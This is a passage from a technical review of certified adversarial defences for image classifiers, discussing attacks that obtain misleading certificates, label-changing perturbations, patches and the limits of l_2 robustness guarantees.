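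Certificates that don't use smoothing can have the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with a deterministic l_∞ certificate for changes of 8/255. On average, about 33% of the altered images received a certificate for a wrong class, while 28% of unaltered images received one for the right class.

None of these certificates is false. Suppose g returns A everywhere within R of the original image and B everywhere within R′ of the altered one. The two balls can't overlap, because g returns only one class at each point. The perturbation between their centres must therefore satisfy

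‖δ‖ ≥ R + R′

An attacker who wants a larger misleading radius has to move the image further. The certificate for the altered image correctly rules out any original of another class within R′, but the real original is further away than that.

The Shadow Attack's perturbations are long enough that people might notice them, and Ghiasi and colleagues support their claim of imperceptibility with example pictures, not a user study. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) introduces GhostCert, an attack that aims to do the same with shorter perturbations. GhostCert confines the change to the regions that matter most to the classifier and follows the natural outlines of objects. In one example, the original image has a radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a wrong answer with radius 1.14 using a perturbation of length 13.3,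 while GhostCert obtained a radius of 1.23 with a perturbation of length 4.

Vo and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers with perturbation lengths from 2 to 10, using 100 correctly classified photographs for each combination of model and noise level. Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert changed the answer almost every time, while the Shadow Attack's success rate stayed near 40%. When the attacker had to get a certificate for a specific wrong class, GhostCert's best success rate was over 80% and the Shadow Attack's was just over 20%. Against DensePure, a smoothed classifier with a diffusion denoiser, success rates at the same noise level ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the perturbation length. Vo and colleagues still found this type of defence the most effective of the three they tested.

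Stronger noise made the attack harder. For the ensemble at σ = 1.0, the misleading radii were smaller than those of the original photographs. Short perturbations also often made the classifier abstain instead of issuing a certificate. A single network at σ = 0.5 abstained in 84% of the attempts to reach a chosen class with a perturbation of length 2.

In a user study, people saw successful images from GhostCert and the Shadow Attack and picked the more natural-looking one. They preferred GhostCert's 74% of the time at a perturbation length of 2 and between 58% and 69% of the time at the greater lengths. This supports the claim that GhostCert's images look better than the Shadow Attack's, but the study did not test whether people could tell GhostCert's images from unaltered photographs. Sen and colleagues' participants noticed adversarial noise on the macaw at a length of 4.1, so GhostCert's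 longest perturbations may well be visible beside the original.

*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) warns that users who take a large radius as a sign that the answer is right have a false sense of security, since certification can't distinguish a clean input from an adversarial one. It also shows that certificates can help an attacker, because they reveal where no adversarial example can lie. An attack that used this information found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation norm by more than 10%.

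### Small changes that alter the true class

If a perturbation inside the certified ball turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another, the classifier is wrong to keep the same label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such inputs invariance adversarial examples. The classifier is too stable and does not respond to a change that people consider important.

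They made examples from MNIST digits, partly with an algorithm and partly by hand, and asked 40 people to label them. An example counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit.

| Limit on the change | How made | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (about 26 on average) | Algorithm | 55% |
| l_∞ of 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| l_∞ of 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
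| l_∞ of 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then ran a certified classifier on the examples with an l_∞ limit of 0.4. Its designers had proved that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of the MNIST test set under any change within that limit. On the 100 examples made by the algorithm, the classifier matched the original label 96% of the time, as the proof suggested it would, but it matched the label people gave the altered digit only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

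The 87% and the 12% are both correct because they are measured by different standards. Certified accuracy compares the model's answer throughout the ball with the original image's label, assuming that no change inside the ball alters the true class. When that assumption fails, certified accuracy counts wrong answers as correct. More robust models therefore agreed with people less often. Of the successful examples with an l_∞ limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none.

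Sharif and colleagues found the same effect with a larger group. They recruited 399 people for three studies, one each for l_0, l_2 and l_∞, and gave some of them images designed to mislead people as well as networks. Changing about 4% of a digit's pixels reduced correct answers to 3%. JSMA alters a similar share, yet people could still read most of its digits, so the difference came from which pixels changed.

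These experiments concern MNIST and mostly l_∞ or l_0 limits, so they don't show that Gaussian smoothing has the problem at the radii it achieves. Changing 26 pixels from black to white has an l_2 length of 5.1, which exceeds the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry. Those changes had lengths of 19 and 22, far larger than any radius certified on that dataset.

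Small or faint objects can be removed with smaller perturbations. Changing k colour pixels by a root-mean-square average of 0.1 per channel gives a perturbation with an l_2 norm of 0.1 × √(3k). A radius of 3.0 therefore covers the removal of a faint object of about 17 by 17 pixels, such as a distant bird against a grey sky. If the photograph is labelled "bird" because of that object, the certificate guarantees the answer "bird" even for a picture of only sky. At a radius of 1.0, the object could be only about 6 by 6 pixels. The problem is therefore rare at present, but it grows with the certified radius.

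Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no simple choice of distance will remove the problem. If a distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, a classifier could take one labelled picture of each class, give any new picture the label of the nearest, and never be wrong. Finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With any other distance, some change that alters the class is shorter than some change that preserves it. If the classifier's answer must stay the same within a radius that includes the class-preserving change, it will be wrong on the class-altering one. A radius small enough to exclude the class-altering change also excludes the class-preserving one.

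### Patches

Drivers can easily see a sticker on a road sign, but they ignore it and read the sign correctly. The attacker only needs to avoid suspicion, which is a weaker requirement than invisibility. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists adversarial stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects among attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically.

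A square patch with sides of s pixels that changes the values beneath it by 0.5 on average (root mean square) has an l_2 length of 0.5 × s√3. A 50-pixel square takes up 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph and has a length of 43. A certified radius of 3.0 covers such a patch only up to 3 by 3 pixels, and a radius of 1.0 covers only a single pixel, so the l_2 guarantee covers no patch large enough to resemble a sticker.

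### How much protection against imperceptible attacks remains

The usual reply is that none of these examples contradicts the theorem. Shifts, colour changes, patches and the perturbations behind misleading certificates have norms greater than R, so they lie outside the threat model. Perturbations that change the true label may lie inside it, but the theorem guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays constant, not that it is correct. Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. accept that the certificates remain valid, and Tramèr et al. say the proof for the MNIST classifier does too.

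Under this reply the mathematics still holds, but part of the reason for wanting it is lost. Researchers adopted the l_2 ball as a substitute for the set of changes people don't notice, and for a 224 by 224 photograph this is reasonable at small radii. Changing one red value by half the brightness range has length 0.5, and many of Sen and colleagues' participants never noticed a change that strong. Spread over the whole picture, the same length is a third of a grey level per coordinate. A classifier that changes its answer under such a perturbation is unreliable, and smoothing rules out such a change in answer for 49% to 71% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the base classifier.

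Even with ordinary adversarial noise, an attacker could leave the certified ball for most photographs while keeping the change hard to see. The just-noticeable length of 4.1 on the macaw corresponds to 3.1 at 224 by 224 pixels, if each coordinate changes by the same amount. The classifiers compared earlier certify between 12% and 23% of photographs at a radius of 3.0. The attack might still fail, since g is often stable well beyond R. For shifts and smooth colour changes, the certificate offers almost no protection at any radius achieved so far.

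Anisotropic noise can extend the certified region in some directions, but the guarantee still only bounds pixel changes. A learned distance such as LPIPS matches human perception more closely, but it relies on a neural network that an attacker might also fool. A claim that smoothing stops imperceptible attacks is therefore accurate only if it states a norm limit, such as "imperceptible changes with an l_2 norm below 0.5".
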